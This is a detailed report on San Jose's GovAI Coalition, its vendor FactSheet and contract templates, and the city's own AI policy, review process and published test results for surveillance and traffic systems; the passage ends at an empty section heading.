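# San Jose's GovAI Coalition and the city's system for buying, reviewing and listing AI

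## How the coalition began, who runs it and who pays for it

The GovAI Coalition is a group of public agencies, most of them American cities and counties, that share AI policies, contract terms and information about AI vendors. The city of San Jose, California, convened it in November 2023. San Jose has about a million residents and 7,000 employees, and like most cities, it buys most of its AI instead of building it. Buyers often cannot learn what data a vendor used to train a system, how the vendor tested it, or what happens to the information that residents and staff enter.

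In 2023, staff at San Jose's Digital Privacy Office, the unit of the city's Information Technology Department that coordinates risk checks on AI, asked companies about privacy and data use in their products, and the companies hesitated to answer. Staff in other agencies shared the concern. The city gives this account on the *Government AI Coalition* page of its website, without naming the vendors or counting the refusals. The best support for it is how quickly other agencies joined the coalition.

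The solution was for agencies to question vendors together. A vendor can easily turn down one city that wants test results, because it can sell to others, but it risks losing more business if it turns down a hundred agencies with the same list of questions. San Jose's staff made this argument in the slides for an early meeting, GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* (2023). They put the members' combined population at about 100 million, or 30% of the United States, and added, "Together we have leverage". That leverage depends on how many of those agencies would refuse to buy from a vendor that doesn't answer, and the coalition has never required its members to refuse.

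### Founding and growth

Khaled Tawfik, San Jose's chief information officer (CIO) since 2022, has chaired the coalition's board and speaks for it in public. *Khaled Tawfik*, a profile in the trade magazine Government Technology, calls him instrumental in forming the group. Three city staff members, Albert Gehami, Leila Doty and Matthew Jacquez, did much of the early organising.

About 50 agencies joined the first video call, in the first week of November 2023. By 7 December there were more than 100, and volunteers had split into five working groups on AI policy, use cases, contract terms, responses to AI incidents, and a Vendor Registry, a shared collection of vendors and their disclosures. The coalition admitted only government agencies in this first phase. According to the December slides, 9.1% of agencies had an AI policy in place, 45.5% were drafting one and 45.5% planned to. These percentages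 match 1, 5 and 5 out of 11, so the poll may have covered as few as 11 agencies. Staff said they were pooling the work because everyone was about to write the same documents separately, and the poll results still fit that explanation.

Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024) counted 140 agencies and 280 users in *Government AI Coalition*, the slides for the 25 January meeting. By then other agencies shared the drafting with San Jose, and the working-group chairs came from Cleveland, Austin, St. Paul, Long Beach, San Diego, San Diego County and TriMet, the transit agency in Portland, Oregon.

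The coalition's main decision that winter was whether to say publicly that it expected vendors to provide the AI FactSheet, a standard form in which a vendor describes its AI system. Approval required a majority of the members present, and each agency would remain free to decide whether to adopt the form formally. Staff scheduled votes on the working groups' drafts and an open letter for the following weeks. On 13 March 2024, the coalition published the letter, the policy templates and the FactSheet.

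The coalition then grew quickly. In November 2024 its members included 250 governments and more than 600 public servants, according to Wiegert's *GovAI Coalition Summit* (2024). By August 2025 the coalition reported over 850 agencies and 2,500 members (GovAI Coalition, 2025). In April 2026 it had more than 900 agencies and 3,000 members, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

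All of these numbers count sign-ups. Joining requires only a registration form, which the city hosts on the GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* page. An agency does not have to adopt a policy, send the FactSheet to a vendor or attend meetings. The GovAI Coalition explained in written answers to questions in spring 2024 that an agency can register as a whole, which gives it a vote in leadership elections, or one of its employees can join alone. Committees also have "visiting" members, who take on no time commitment or continuing duties, according to *EP45 GovAI Coalition*, a podcast page from ICMA, a professional association for local government managers.

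The coalition's figure of 900 agencies rests on a loose definition of "agency." Its public membership list names a little over 600, and the rest presumably have not agreed to be listed or have only an individual employee in the group. Several names appear twice, and Los Angeles County has six entries, one for the county and five for its departments. The list also includes universities, a cemetery district and the office of a member of Congress. Such a broad membership is reasonable for a network meant for sharing documents, but the figure does not mean that 900 governments buy AI on the coalition's terms. In August 2025 the coalition reported that members had written AI policies from its templates, but it did not say how many had done so.

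The number of volunteers is a better measure of the coalition's activity than the number of members. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Executive Director*, the GovAI Coalition said it had more than 600 volunteers, about a fifth of its 3,000 members.

### Who runs it

The city's website lists eight agencies on the board: San Jose, which chairs it, the cities of Bellevue, Long Beach, San Antonio, San Diego and St. Paul, Colorado's Department of Revenue, and TriMet. Four of the eight supplied working-group chairs in the first winter. The board has since changed, or at least grown. Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026*, the programme for the coalition's next conference, also lists officials from Kansas City, Missouri, and Westfield, Indiana, as board members.

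Committees do the work under the board. In August 2025 there were six, covering readiness and adoption, data governance, procurement, industry relations, use cases, and community engagement. The number has ranged from five to seven. A facilitation team from San Jose handled operations, so for most of its existence the coalition had no payroll of its own. The members' employers paid for the staff time, San Jose most of all. Gehami and colleagues had already seen the limits of this arrangement in January 2024, when they proposed a funding committee to apply for joint grants, including one for a "dedicated resource".

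Only government staff can sit on the board or chair a committee, though academics and civil society groups can co-chair. The coalition opened to companies after the public launch, and they can take part in most activities except those that may involve procurement. The coalition says this exception protects vendors, who might otherwise be disqualified from later bids. The exception also keeps vendors out of discussions about buying, but it does not cover the coalition's other work, such as policy templates, in which vendors can also have an interest.

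In spring 2024, a questioner asked whether the coalition would analyse its own processes for conflicts of interest. The coalition answered that it reported its work publicly, would keep holding public meetings, and was still led by government practitioners. It offered no disclosure rule or recusal procedure. In the same exchange, a participant from Portland said the city's procurement staff had warned that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of laws on transparency and fairness to vendors. The coalition replied that it had heard legal advice ranging from "this is necessary" to "this cannot be done", and that the answer depended on what an agency asks and how it gets the information.

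### The summit and its sponsors

Companies are most visible at the annual summit, which San Jose and the coalition have held at the city's convention centre since December 2024. Their partner is Government Technology, a division of the media and events company e.Republic. For 2026, public employees pay $200 for the two main days and $50 for the third day's town hall, which only government staff may attend. The registration page directs companies to e.Republic's sponsorship sales staff. GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025* lists Amazon Web Services as a sponsor, and its *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* lists Granicus, which sells software to governments. In a brochure for its 2026 events, e.Republic describes the audience as CIOs, directors, policymakers and elected officials.

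Sponsors also speak at the conference, and the 2026 programme has an "Industry Partner Panel" in the main hall on the first morning. A Granicus employee sits on the panel where participants will receive the coalition's draft framework for governing AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy), and another sits on a session about when governments should build their own software and when they should buy it. Public officials moderate both, and the second also includes public employees and a nonprofit that works on open contracting. There is no evidence that a sponsor has altered a coalition document. But the coalition promises "vendor accountability" while its conference depends partly on vendors' money, and the event's listing does not show how e.Republic and the coalition divide that money.

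The partnership also affects what outsiders read about the coalition. Government Technology and its sister publication Industry Insider — California have covered it closely, and both disclose the summit connection in footnotes. They are good sources for dates and quotations, but they are not disinterested judges of whether the coalition works.

### The move to a nonprofit

On 7 April 2026 the San Jose City Council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. The agenda item, as published in tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), authorised the city manager to establish a nonprofit corporation and spend a $150,000 Packard Foundation grant on forming it and obtaining nonprofit status. Tawfik told the council the process would take about nine months. The goal was 501(c)(3) status, the federal category for charities, which exempts an organisation from income tax and lets donors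 deduct their gifts. Until then the coalition would work under a fiscal sponsor, an existing nonprofit that receives and manages money for projects that lack their own tax-exempt status.

The new structure reduces the city's formal control of the coalition. Board members will still be government officials, but they will serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their agencies, and no city will have a reserved seat. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the resolution calls for at least six committees, that the board will choose an executive director to run daily operations, and that the coalition plans to earn money from paid events, training and private sponsors. San Jose's chief innovation officer, Stephen Caines, told Government Technology that the city would still "continue to lead and shape" the coalition. Without a reserved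 seat, its ability to do so will depend on whether the board keeps choosing people from San Jose.

Supporters gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that dedicated staff could give members more time than volunteers can, as Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's CIO and a board member, told San José Spotlight. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent* also reported the hope that paid staff would produce more guidance on transparency, bias and accountability. The second reason was funding. According to the memo to the council, other foundations had shown interest but were reluctant to give while the coalition remained a government project. Tawfik likewise described the new model to Andrews (2026), in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, as a route to philanthropic funding and long-term stability.

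Press reports of the vote quote nobody who objected to company sponsorship, though Councilmember Peter Ortiz raised separate concerns about bias and the effect of AI on jobs. Relying on vendors' money would give the coalition a reason to press them less hard for information they would sometimes prefer not to share. But the likely alternative is membership dues, which would probably drive away the small agencies that have the least expertise of their own. A government-only board and a diverse set of funders offer some protection. The job advertisement asks the new director to seek corporate sponsorships while "protecting the Coalition's independence, credibility, and public-interest mission".

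The grants on record suggest that the coalition will be under pressure to find sponsors. The Packard Foundation's *City of San Jose* lists the original $150,000 as a 12-month grant made in 2025. Its *Hopewell Fund*, which lists grants to the nonprofit that became the coalition's fiscal sponsor, includes two more from 2026. One is $118,000 over 12 months for the "spinout" from the city, and the other is $450,000 over 36 months for core support, or $150,000 a year. The coalition is advertising the executive director's job at $185,000 to $230,000, before benefits, and expects that person to recruit a small team. Packard's 2026 grants come to $268,000 in the first year, enough for a director and not much else. After that, the core grant will not cover even the lowest advertised salary.

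By early December 2026 the conversion was partly done. The coalition had moved its finances from the city to the Hopewell Fund, as Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot* also reported, but it was still a sponsored project and not yet an independent charity. The conversion was not late, since the nine months from the vote end in January 2027. The first review of applications for executive director was due on 16 September, but in November the summit programme still listed Tawfik as board chair and no executive director. Tawfik had promised further news at the summit, which runs from 9 to 11 December, and the agenda for the government-only town hall on the last day includes a discussion of the coalition's future.

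## The FactSheet and contract templates, and what vendors disclose

The coalition's common list of questions for vendors became the FactSheet, and its other templates cover the rest of the purchasing process. The vendor agreement, a set of AI terms for the purchase contract, is the only template meant to bind a vendor directly, and it does so only once the vendor signs it.

| Document | Who completes or adapts it, and when | What binds the vendor |
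|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Agency staff, for a vote by the governing body | Nothing until the agency writes the policy's demands into a purchase |
| Handbook | The agency's AI lead, to carry out the policy | Nothing directly |
| FactSheet | The vendor, during a purchase or earlier by choice | Nothing, unless the agency makes it a condition |
| Vendor Registry | The vendor, by submitting a FactSheet | A pledge with no stated penalty |
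| Vendor agreement | Legal, procurement and IT staff, before the call for bids or the contract | All of its terms, once signed |
| Incident response plan | Cybersecurity, privacy and AI staff, before anything goes wrong | Nothing directly |
| Contract hub | Agencies, by sharing contracts they already hold | Whatever the first agency negotiated |

### Following a purchase

An agency starts with the model AI policy, which its staff edit and take to a city council or similar body. According to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), the policy covers prohibited uses, staff roles and the retirement of old systems. It also requires vendors to complete the FactSheet and comply with the vendor agreement, so if a council passes the template unedited, its staff must ask vendors for both.

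The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) sets out steps for applying the policy. Staff first ask three questions about a product, and a single yes means it counts as AI. One question is whether the company markets the product with words such as "personalized" or "adaptive". The agency's AI lead then estimates the risk from the severity of the possible harm and whether the people affected can opt out. This estimate depends heavily on judgement. In the handbook's own example, a chatbot that tells residents how to apply for welfare could be medium or high risk depending on the context.

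Medium- and high-risk systems go to a full review, where the vendor completes the FactSheet and the department that wants the product completes a separate impact assessment. If the agency is inviting competing bids, every bidder fills in a FactSheet. After approval, the agency publishes the FactSheet and the assessment in an online inventory. Low-risk products can skip the full review, so an agency that follows the handbook may buy one without seeing a FactSheet.

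Some AI also reaches staff without a purchase that would trigger these steps. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) points to free chatbots and to AI features that vendors add to existing software. It also found that local governments lacked clear accountability for purchases below cost thresholds. Under the handbook, an agency can start a new review when a vendor updates a product, but this depends on someone noticing the update.

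Vendors can submit a FactSheet to the Vendor Registry before any purchase, and agencies can use the registry to compare products and share their experience of vendors. On the original intake form, the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information*, companies pledged to follow the coalition's responsible AI practices and to maintain a FactSheet for each AI system they intended to sell to governments. The pledge specified no penalty or enforcer. The coalition has since replaced the form. The coalition had aimed for 100 FactSheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025, but in August 2025 it reported only "50+".

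### What a contract can add

Agency staff attach the vendor agreement first to the call for bids and then to the contract. According to the GovAI Coalition's guide, the agreement has ten provisions, including ones on performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. A vendor that signs must also submit a FactSheet, which is otherwise voluntary, and keep it up to date.

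A contract in Everett, Washington, has AI terms on the same five subjects. The clauses do not name the coalition, so the likeness does not prove that Everett used the template, but they show what such terms can require. Under the City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), a two-year contract worth $460,000, the software company Govstream must:

- give the city the means to monitor accuracy, including rates of false positives and false negatives;
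- provide evidence that it manages bias, and document how it assesses it;
- let city staff override any output;
- explain how the system produces its outputs, including where the training data came from;
- give auditors the access they need at no extra cost, and keep records for at least seven years after the final payment.

The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, an exhibit to the same contract, add remedies. Govstream must stop using an AI feature immediately if the city asks. If the city decides that a feature violates the requirements, Govstream has 30 days to fix it, replace it or confirm that it is unsuitable. Failure to comply is a material breach, which is serious enough to give the city legal remedies. Govstream must also cover related claims by third parties. The contract gives the city more than a FactSheet does, because the city can demand evidence and act on what it finds.

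Such terms help only if a vendor accepts them and staff use them. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* page lists the coalition's agreement among its model clauses, but warns that even a strict contract is no guarantee and that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

The incident response plan covers what the agency does when an AI system fails, for example by leaking confidential information or routinely giving wrong answers. Staff adapt it to their own procedures or merge it with an existing cybersecurity plan. If they need the vendor to investigate, the contract has to require it.

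Cooperative purchasing, in which one agency buys under a contract that another has already negotiated, could spread good terms to agencies with little bargaining power. The coalition built a contract hub for this with Pavilion, a company that runs a free search service for public contracts. In slides from August 2025, the coalition counted more than 50 contracts in the hub and said members had submitted more than 100.

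Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* defines AI contracts loosely. The examples on its page include a Texas contract with Ernst & Young for AI products and services, but also a University of California contract for temporary IT staff. An older copy of the page showed two contracts for fleet management and tracking. A listing also doesn't mean that a contract includes the coalition's terms.

Reusing contracts can spread weak terms as easily as strong ones. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida, and found that 77% were boilerplate and about 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. These were state contracts, not a sample from the hub, but an agency that buys under a similar contract gets little protection specific to AI.

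### What the FactSheet asks

The FactSheet is based on the City of San José's earlier *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, which credits IBM Research's AI FactSheets 360 project as its inspiration. IBM researchers proposed factsheets in 2019 as a way for suppliers of AI services to document their own products. They modelled the idea on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a company's own statement that its product meets a standard.

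In the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, the vendor describes the system's purpose and the field it is meant for. The vendor then describes the training data, test data and type of model, and states whether it obtained the training data legally and licensed it fully. The vendor also reports the system's performance measures and current scores, and explains how customers can monitor them after deployment.

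Other questions cover bias, robustness (how the system handles unusual inputs), and the conditions in which it works best and worst. A second part has six questions about impact, including whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias and whether people with disabilities can use it.

Vendors answer the FactSheet in their own words and at any length. It is usually said to have 23 questions, which matches an older version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, if the boxes for the vendor's and system's names are counted. The later version adds a box for data protection standards and certifications. By August 2025 the coalition had updated its templates again and added a separate FactSheet for service providers. The new FactSheet probably addresses a problem noted in the handbook, that consultants may use AI in their work for an agency without selling it an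 AI product.

The coalition's form covers more subjects than San Jose's did but asks for less detail about performance. San Jose asked for numerical measures where possible, suggested suitable ones, and told vendors to specify whether they had calculated the scores on their training data, since a system can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. The coalition asks what the metrics are and how the system currently scores on them, which makes it easier for vendors to answer vaguely.

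The older coalition version came with a sample answer, adapted from IBM, about a system that classifies sounds. The sample included the dataset's name, its split between training and testing, and three numerical scores. The later form omits the sample, but the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Starter Guide* links to examples.

### Wordly's answers

Wordly sells live transcription and translation, which San Jose uses at council meetings. In its *AI FactSheet*, the company reports a word error rate, roughly the share of words that a transcript gets wrong, of under 10% for most of its more than 50 languages and under 5% for the five most used. Wordly also discloses a bias towards masculine pronouns when the system translates from a language without grammatical gender into one that has it. Background noise and music make its transcripts worse.

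Wordly's translation scores are less helpful. The company uses BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches the wording of human ones, but gives no numbers. It rates every language at least "good" and the top five "excellent", without naming the five. Wordly is right that BLEU scores do not compare well across languages, but it could still have listed a score for each. A city that wants the service for Vietnamese speakers cannot tell whether Vietnamese is in the top five or among the languages with an error rate above 10%. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* includes word error rate among its metrics, which could help a purchasing officer ask for the missing figures.

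The answer on training data leaves out even more. Wordly uses models that other companies trained on data they collected themselves. Wordly promises that no customer data goes into the models and says the companies stipulate that they collected their data legally. But it names neither the companies nor the data, so a buyer does not know whom to ask. Wordly tests the models on its proprietary data, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

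Wordly did not directly answer some other questions. When asked whether anyone had studied the system's bias or accuracy, it replied that bias affecting accuracy or reliability is generally not present in its type of model. It did not say whether a study exists, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the masculine pronouns. On accessibility for people with disabilities, it mentioned a choice of interfaces but no standard. Wordly also tests its models at least quarterly and switches to better ones without customers having to opt in, so the figures on the form can go out of date without a buyer noticing.

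### What 39 FactSheets contained

Wordly's mix of useful and missing answers is typical. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and some restricted. Two researchers scored the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, in which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means substantive disclosure. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in all.

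Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score of 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. A typical low-scoring answer was that the company had collected its datasets "with proprietary methods". A chatbot vendor scored 2 for explaining that it trained on its government customers' published web pages. A writing software company that scored 3 said it used a random sample of text from its free accounts after removing identifying details.

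Vendors' answers about performance were worse. In 21 FactSheets the vendor gave no results, and 18 of those named a metric but gave no number. The paper also gives 22 as the number with the lowest score on evaluation, without explaining the difference. No answer about performance scored 3, because none gave both results and a detailed account of the testing. One vendor scored 2 because it reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90% but did not describe the test. By these standards, Wordly would probably get a 2 for performance and a 1 for training data.

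Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. That figure may be useful to a buyer, but it does not measure how often the reports are wrong.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, and nobody checked whether it was true. Kuehnert and colleagues report that the coalition reviews submissions mainly for completeness. The sample may also make the industry look more open than it is, since these vendors had chosen to take part. The rubric's creators did not design it for this form, and another team might have matched its categories to the questions differently. That could change some scores, but 21 of the FactSheets would still contain no numbers.

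### Why vendors hold back

Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues three main reasons. They expected anything they wrote to a government to be released under public-records law. They also worried about competitors, and one said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". And many had built their products on other companies' models, such as GPT-4, so they did not know what the training data contained. The form is written for vendors who can see the whole system, but often they can't. Some vendors suggested adding standard options for the common underlying models, which is sensible because buyers would at least learn whose model a product uses.

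None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees. The reasons may differ at the largest technology companies, which have bigger legal departments and in some cases build the underlying models themselves.

Publishing the forms also encourages vendors to treat them as advertising. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet, and others used theirs to promise that they would "revolutionize government operations" or "help municipalities maximize efficiency". Some buyers were content with this, including a finance specialist at a small city who did not want technical detail and cared only about how the product solved the problem.

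Kuehnert and colleagues see the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and do not conclude that it has failed. In their view, the agency can follow up on a vague answer. When a vendor writes that results "totally depend on the use case", for example, the agency can describe its own use and ask again. One city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship".

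The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders, volunteered in its meetings and presented early findings at a summit workshop. They still published unflattering scores, which counts in their favour. Their hopeful reading has weaker support, because it rests on interviews and the study did not track whether follow-up questions produced the missing information. Follow-up also requires staff who know what to ask. According to the GovAI Coalition's starter guide, the person an agency chooses as its "AI expert" need not be one yet. That makes it easier for a small agency to get started, but its new expert may not recognise that a test result is missing.

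The coalition has considered giving vendors a badge or "stamp of approval". In one version, the badge's level would depend on the quality of the vendor's FactSheet, so it would certify how well a company describes itself. Kuehnert and colleagues advise against certifying quality on FactSheets alone, and their results support this advice. They recommend combining FactSheets with independent audits, pilots and system tests, and having agencies tell each other how past purchases went.

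### Who uses the templates

The coalition aimed for 100 agencies to adopt policies or practices based on its templates by March 2025. Its August 2025 report did not include a count of the agencies that had done so. The coalition should be able to supply one, since it encourages members to upload their finished policies to a shared repository.

Kuehnert and colleagues write that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organisations use the FactSheet, citing a 2024 article by Chinmayi Sharma and Sam Adler. The coalition had a similar number of members in November 2024, about 250 governments, so the figure for organisations may be a count of members rather than users. The figure for vendors is also hard to reconcile with 39 completed forms a year later, unless most vendors sent theirs straight to agencies.

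San Jose clearly uses the FactSheet, and Wordly's copy includes questions that mention the city by name. There is little evidence that other governments use the FactSheet or the coalition's vendor agreement. The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* cites the coalition's buyer's guide to generative AI, but that does not show that the District uses either document. Everett's contract covers bias, oversight and audits, as the vendor agreement does, but other model contracts cover them too, so the overlap does not show that Everett used the coalition's version.

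## How San Jose reviews, restricts and publishes its own AI systems

San Jose uses the FactSheet as one input when it reviews its own AI. It also has guidelines for staff who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or code on request) and a policy for every AI system the city deploys.

### Rules for staff who use generative AI

The city issued its generative AI guidelines on 20 July 2023, before it founded the coalition. They apply to employees, contractors, interns and volunteers doing city work. The current version, the City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), bases the risk of a use on how much harm would result if the information leaked and how much would result if someone relied on the output.

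| Risk | Typical uses | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emails to colleagues, outlines of internal documents, questions about a public document | Staff check the output |
| Mid | Council memos, calls for bids, job advertisements, social media posts, images, translations, code | Staff review the output thoroughly and find real sources for any facts |
| High | Judging job applicants, employees or bids; imitating a voice or generating other audio | Prohibited unless the Information Technology Department approves |

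The guidelines do not use these labels consistently. They list memos, calls for bids and job advertisements under the mid-risk heading but describe them as high-risk in the text below it. Programming is high-risk in the change log but mid-risk in the appendix. High-risk uses need approval, so programmers could disagree about whether they have to ask for it.

Staff may enter only information fit for public release into an AI tool, unless the city has issued or approved the tool. The city began issuing ChatGPT Teams licences in January 2025. With other tools, the company may be able to see and reuse what staff type, and a breach could expose it. Residents can request prompts and outputs from any tool under California's Public Records Act, so employees must keep a separate account for city work.

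Employees are responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI and must check it against sources such as official city documents. They must always label AI-generated images, video and audio, and embed the label in the image or in every frame. Text needs a label only if AI wrote all of it or it still reads as if AI did, so a council memo drafted with ChatGPT and edited well can go out unlabelled.

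Staff also have to record each new kind of use once, on a form that takes about a minute. The answers are anonymous, which probably makes people more willing to fill in the form but prevents managers from using it to find out who is following the rules.

The April 2025 revision mostly loosened the guidelines. It allowed staff to use non-public information in approved tools, required them to record each type of use only once, and moved programming out of the prohibited category. It also clarified when to label text and added a section on energy and water, with requests that staff use a search engine for general questions and write fewer prompts.

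This appears to be the latest version. The city asks staff to check for changes every quarter, but the text is more than a year and a half old and still gives 2021 as an example of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff.

### The 2024 AI policy

The wider policy grew out of a self-assessment, apparently from 2023, in which San José compared its practices with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Staff graded the city from 1 to 4 on each of 72 items and concluded that it needed a formal policy, more training and better ways of testing systems already in use.

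The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* took effect on 28 June 2024. It has eight principles: effectiveness, transparency, equity, accountability, human-centred design, privacy, security and safety, and workforce empowerment. These are broad, and the duties that follow have more practical effect. Anyone buying or using an AI system for the city must have it reviewed and obtain technical documents about it. The finance department must ask bidders whether their products use AI.

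Tawfik, as CIO, has overall responsibility. Under him, the digital privacy officer coordinates reviews, and the information security officer oversees security. Staff who break the rules can lose their jobs, and contractors who break them may be in breach of contract.

The policy bans several uses outright:

- real-time and covert biometric identification, which means recognising people by physical traits such as their faces;
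- emotion analysis, such as software that labels someone angry or nervous from their face or movements;
- fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety, without meaningful human oversight;
- social scoring, or tracking and classifying people by their behaviour, status or personal characteristics;
- manipulating people's thinking and behaviour.

Read literally, the first ban covers only identification that is both real-time and covert, so it would not stop police from searching recorded footage for a face. The city's handbook lists facial recognition among the systems that need a review, which suggests that officials do not consider all of it banned.

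Employees who learn that an AI system has caused harm must tell their supervisor, the digital privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations within 24 hours. The policy does not define harm or require similar notice to the public.

The city must also stop using a system once staff or the digital privacy officer decide that it no longer produces a positive outcome. The CIO can grant an exception, and must approve a gradual phase-out if stopping suddenly would disrupt services. There are no criteria or time limits for exceptions, and the city does not have to publish them. This gives a lot of discretion to the CIO, who also directs the city's technology projects. However, the policy allows exceptions only to the retirement rule, not to the banned uses.

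In April 2026 StateScoop reported that city officials had approved an updated framework for AI and data. The article, which relied on a LinkedIn post by Tawfik, said the aim was to formalise how the city evaluates and deploys AI, but it described no specific change. The copy of the 7 April council agenda on tldrgov lists the coalition's move to a nonprofit as the Information Technology Department's item and lists no AI policy with it. Government Technology also covered only the nonprofit vote. Tawfik and the city manager signed the 2024 policy as an administrative document, so they may have approved the update the same way. Because it is unclear what the update changed, the 2024 text remains the best guide to the city's rules.

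### The AI review, applied to an invented chatbot

The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) divides the review into seven steps. It has the same three-question checklist as the coalition's handbook and the same two risk factors, the severity of harm and whether people can opt out. Suppose, for example, that the city's planning department wants to buy a chatbot that answers residents' questions about permits.

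The department first sends a purchase request to the Digital Privacy Office. The chatbot counts as AI because it uses data to make recommendations.

Next, the digital privacy officer estimates the risk. The severity of harm depends on what the system produces, how closely people oversee it, what area of life it affects, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The chatbot's risk is lower because residents could phone the permit desk instead, and because the chatbot would give information without deciding applications. But nobody would check an answer before a resident acted on it, and a homeowner who built something based on bad advice might have to tear it down.

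The officer would probably rate the chatbot as medium risk. If it also rejected incomplete applications, the rating should be higher. In unclear cases, the handbook's rule of thumb is to choose the higher category.

The handbook's risk tables conflate how dangerous a system is with how well it is documented. They list known accuracy figures as a sign of low risk and missing documentation as a sign of high risk. A well-documented system can still do serious damage, so the officer has to assess the two separately.

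A medium rating requires a full assessment, for which the vendor provides a FactSheet and the planning department completes an impact assessment form. On the form, the department must explain why it wants automation and what else it considered. It must also explain how residents will know they are talking to a machine, how they can correct an error, who can switch the system off and how the service would continue without it. Correcting errors would be the hardest part for a permit chatbot, because a resident may not discover a wrong answer until an inspector arrives.

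If a system carries significant risk or is of particular public interest, the office also consults residents in person, especially those who have trouble commenting online because of language or internet access. A permit chatbot might not meet either condition. The digital privacy officer and the Cybersecurity Office then approve the proposal, reject it or ask for changes. The CIO can send a case to a council committee, and some high-risk systems may need approval from the full council. A non-voting outside advisory group of experts and members of the public meets quarterly.

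Before launch, a medium- or high-risk system may need a data usage protocol, which sets out what data the city collects, who can see it, how long the city keeps it and which uses are banned. For example, the chatbot's protocol could forbid inspectors from searching residents' questions for signs of illegal building work. Staff receive training, and the office adds the system to the city's public register.

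The generative AI guidelines would also apply. Their suggested label for public chatbots includes the warning "Do not use it as an official source", which is a problem for a resident who needs to know whether to apply for a permit.

Once the chatbot was running, its protocol would require the planning department to submit a short report each year on measures such as accuracy, effectiveness and cost.

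### Proposals the city has refused

The Digital Privacy Office was turning down technology under the city's privacy policy before the AI policy existed. The city's *San José Digital Privacy and AI Manual* (2023) promised "a predictable review process based on precedent", and the city's *Digital Privacy Precedent* lists past decisions. The list is undated, but its contents point to 2022.

One vendor proposed cameras in public places to identify and track chronically homeless people. The office rejected this as highly invasive monitoring of people who posed no immediate threat to life or serious threat to property. Another proposal would have put the city's licence-plate data into a vendor's database, open to every police agency that used the system. The office refused because other agencies could have searched the data without the city's approval, including to investigate someone's immigration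 status.

The office also rejected bands that would have tracked children's health and location at school, although the vendor offered to pay the city $10,000. It turned down a pilot of ten light poles with cameras because the system did not handle video securely.

These cases show that the review can stop a project. They are weaker evidence that it can stop a project a powerful department wants, because all four entries describe something a vendor offered or would have done. The city also chose which cases to publish. The police department's plan for licence-plate cameras went ahead after a privacy assessment and outreach to about 100 community organisations and more than 200 families.

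San Jose refused the shared database, but its police still share data with other agencies one at a time. By the end of 2024, they had access to 183 outside camera networks that also used the city's vendor, Flock. The city's privacy officer checked the access logs and found that all the active users of San Jose's data were California agencies.

### What the annual reports have found

The City of San José publishes protocols and annual reports for these systems on its *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* page. These documents include test results, some of them embarrassing, of a kind that most vendors leave out of their FactSheets.

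In a test dated March 2024, the licence-plate cameras read 317 of 358 plates correctly, or 89%. On cloudy or rainy nights they read 81% correctly, but that sample had only 26 plates. The city reused these results in its next report because the technology had not changed, although the number of cameras had grown from 149 to 474. Those cameras made 361 million reads in 2024, so an 11% error rate would mean about 40 million misreads. Most would not match a wanted vehicle, and officers are supposed to confirm a match before acting on it.

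AI cameras that monitor traffic at intersections performed much worse at first. In late 2022, only 3 of the 26 near misses that staff checked were real. In 2023, staff counted 24 drivers running red lights at one intersection, and the system reported 7. By October 2024, it reported 40 against a manual count of 44, which the city called 91% accuracy.

That last figure compares two totals without checking whether they refer to the same cars, so false alarms could offset missed violations and make the result look better than it is. The 2022 test checked whether individual alerts were correct, which is a better way to find false alarms.

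The privacy officer found the transportation department compliant every year, including when almost nine in ten near-miss alerts were wrong. The officer was judging whether the department had followed its data rules, which it could do even if the system performed badly. The reports recommended that people check the alerts before using them for planning, and the protocol bars the city from using the system to issue tickets.

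Police counted 51 false alarms among 270 alerts from gunshot detectors between February and December 2023. After recalibration in July, the share of alerts that police confirmed as gunshots rose from about half to about 80%. The city did not calculate how many shots the detectors missed.

In its earlier self-assessment, the city gave itself 1.7 out of 4 for measuring risks, its lowest score in any category. It attributed this partly to questions about building AI models, which San Jose rarely does. The annual reports suggest that the weakness also extends to testing products the city buys. The 2023 traffic report covered only one of six intersections because evaluation was expensive.

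### The register and what it leaves out

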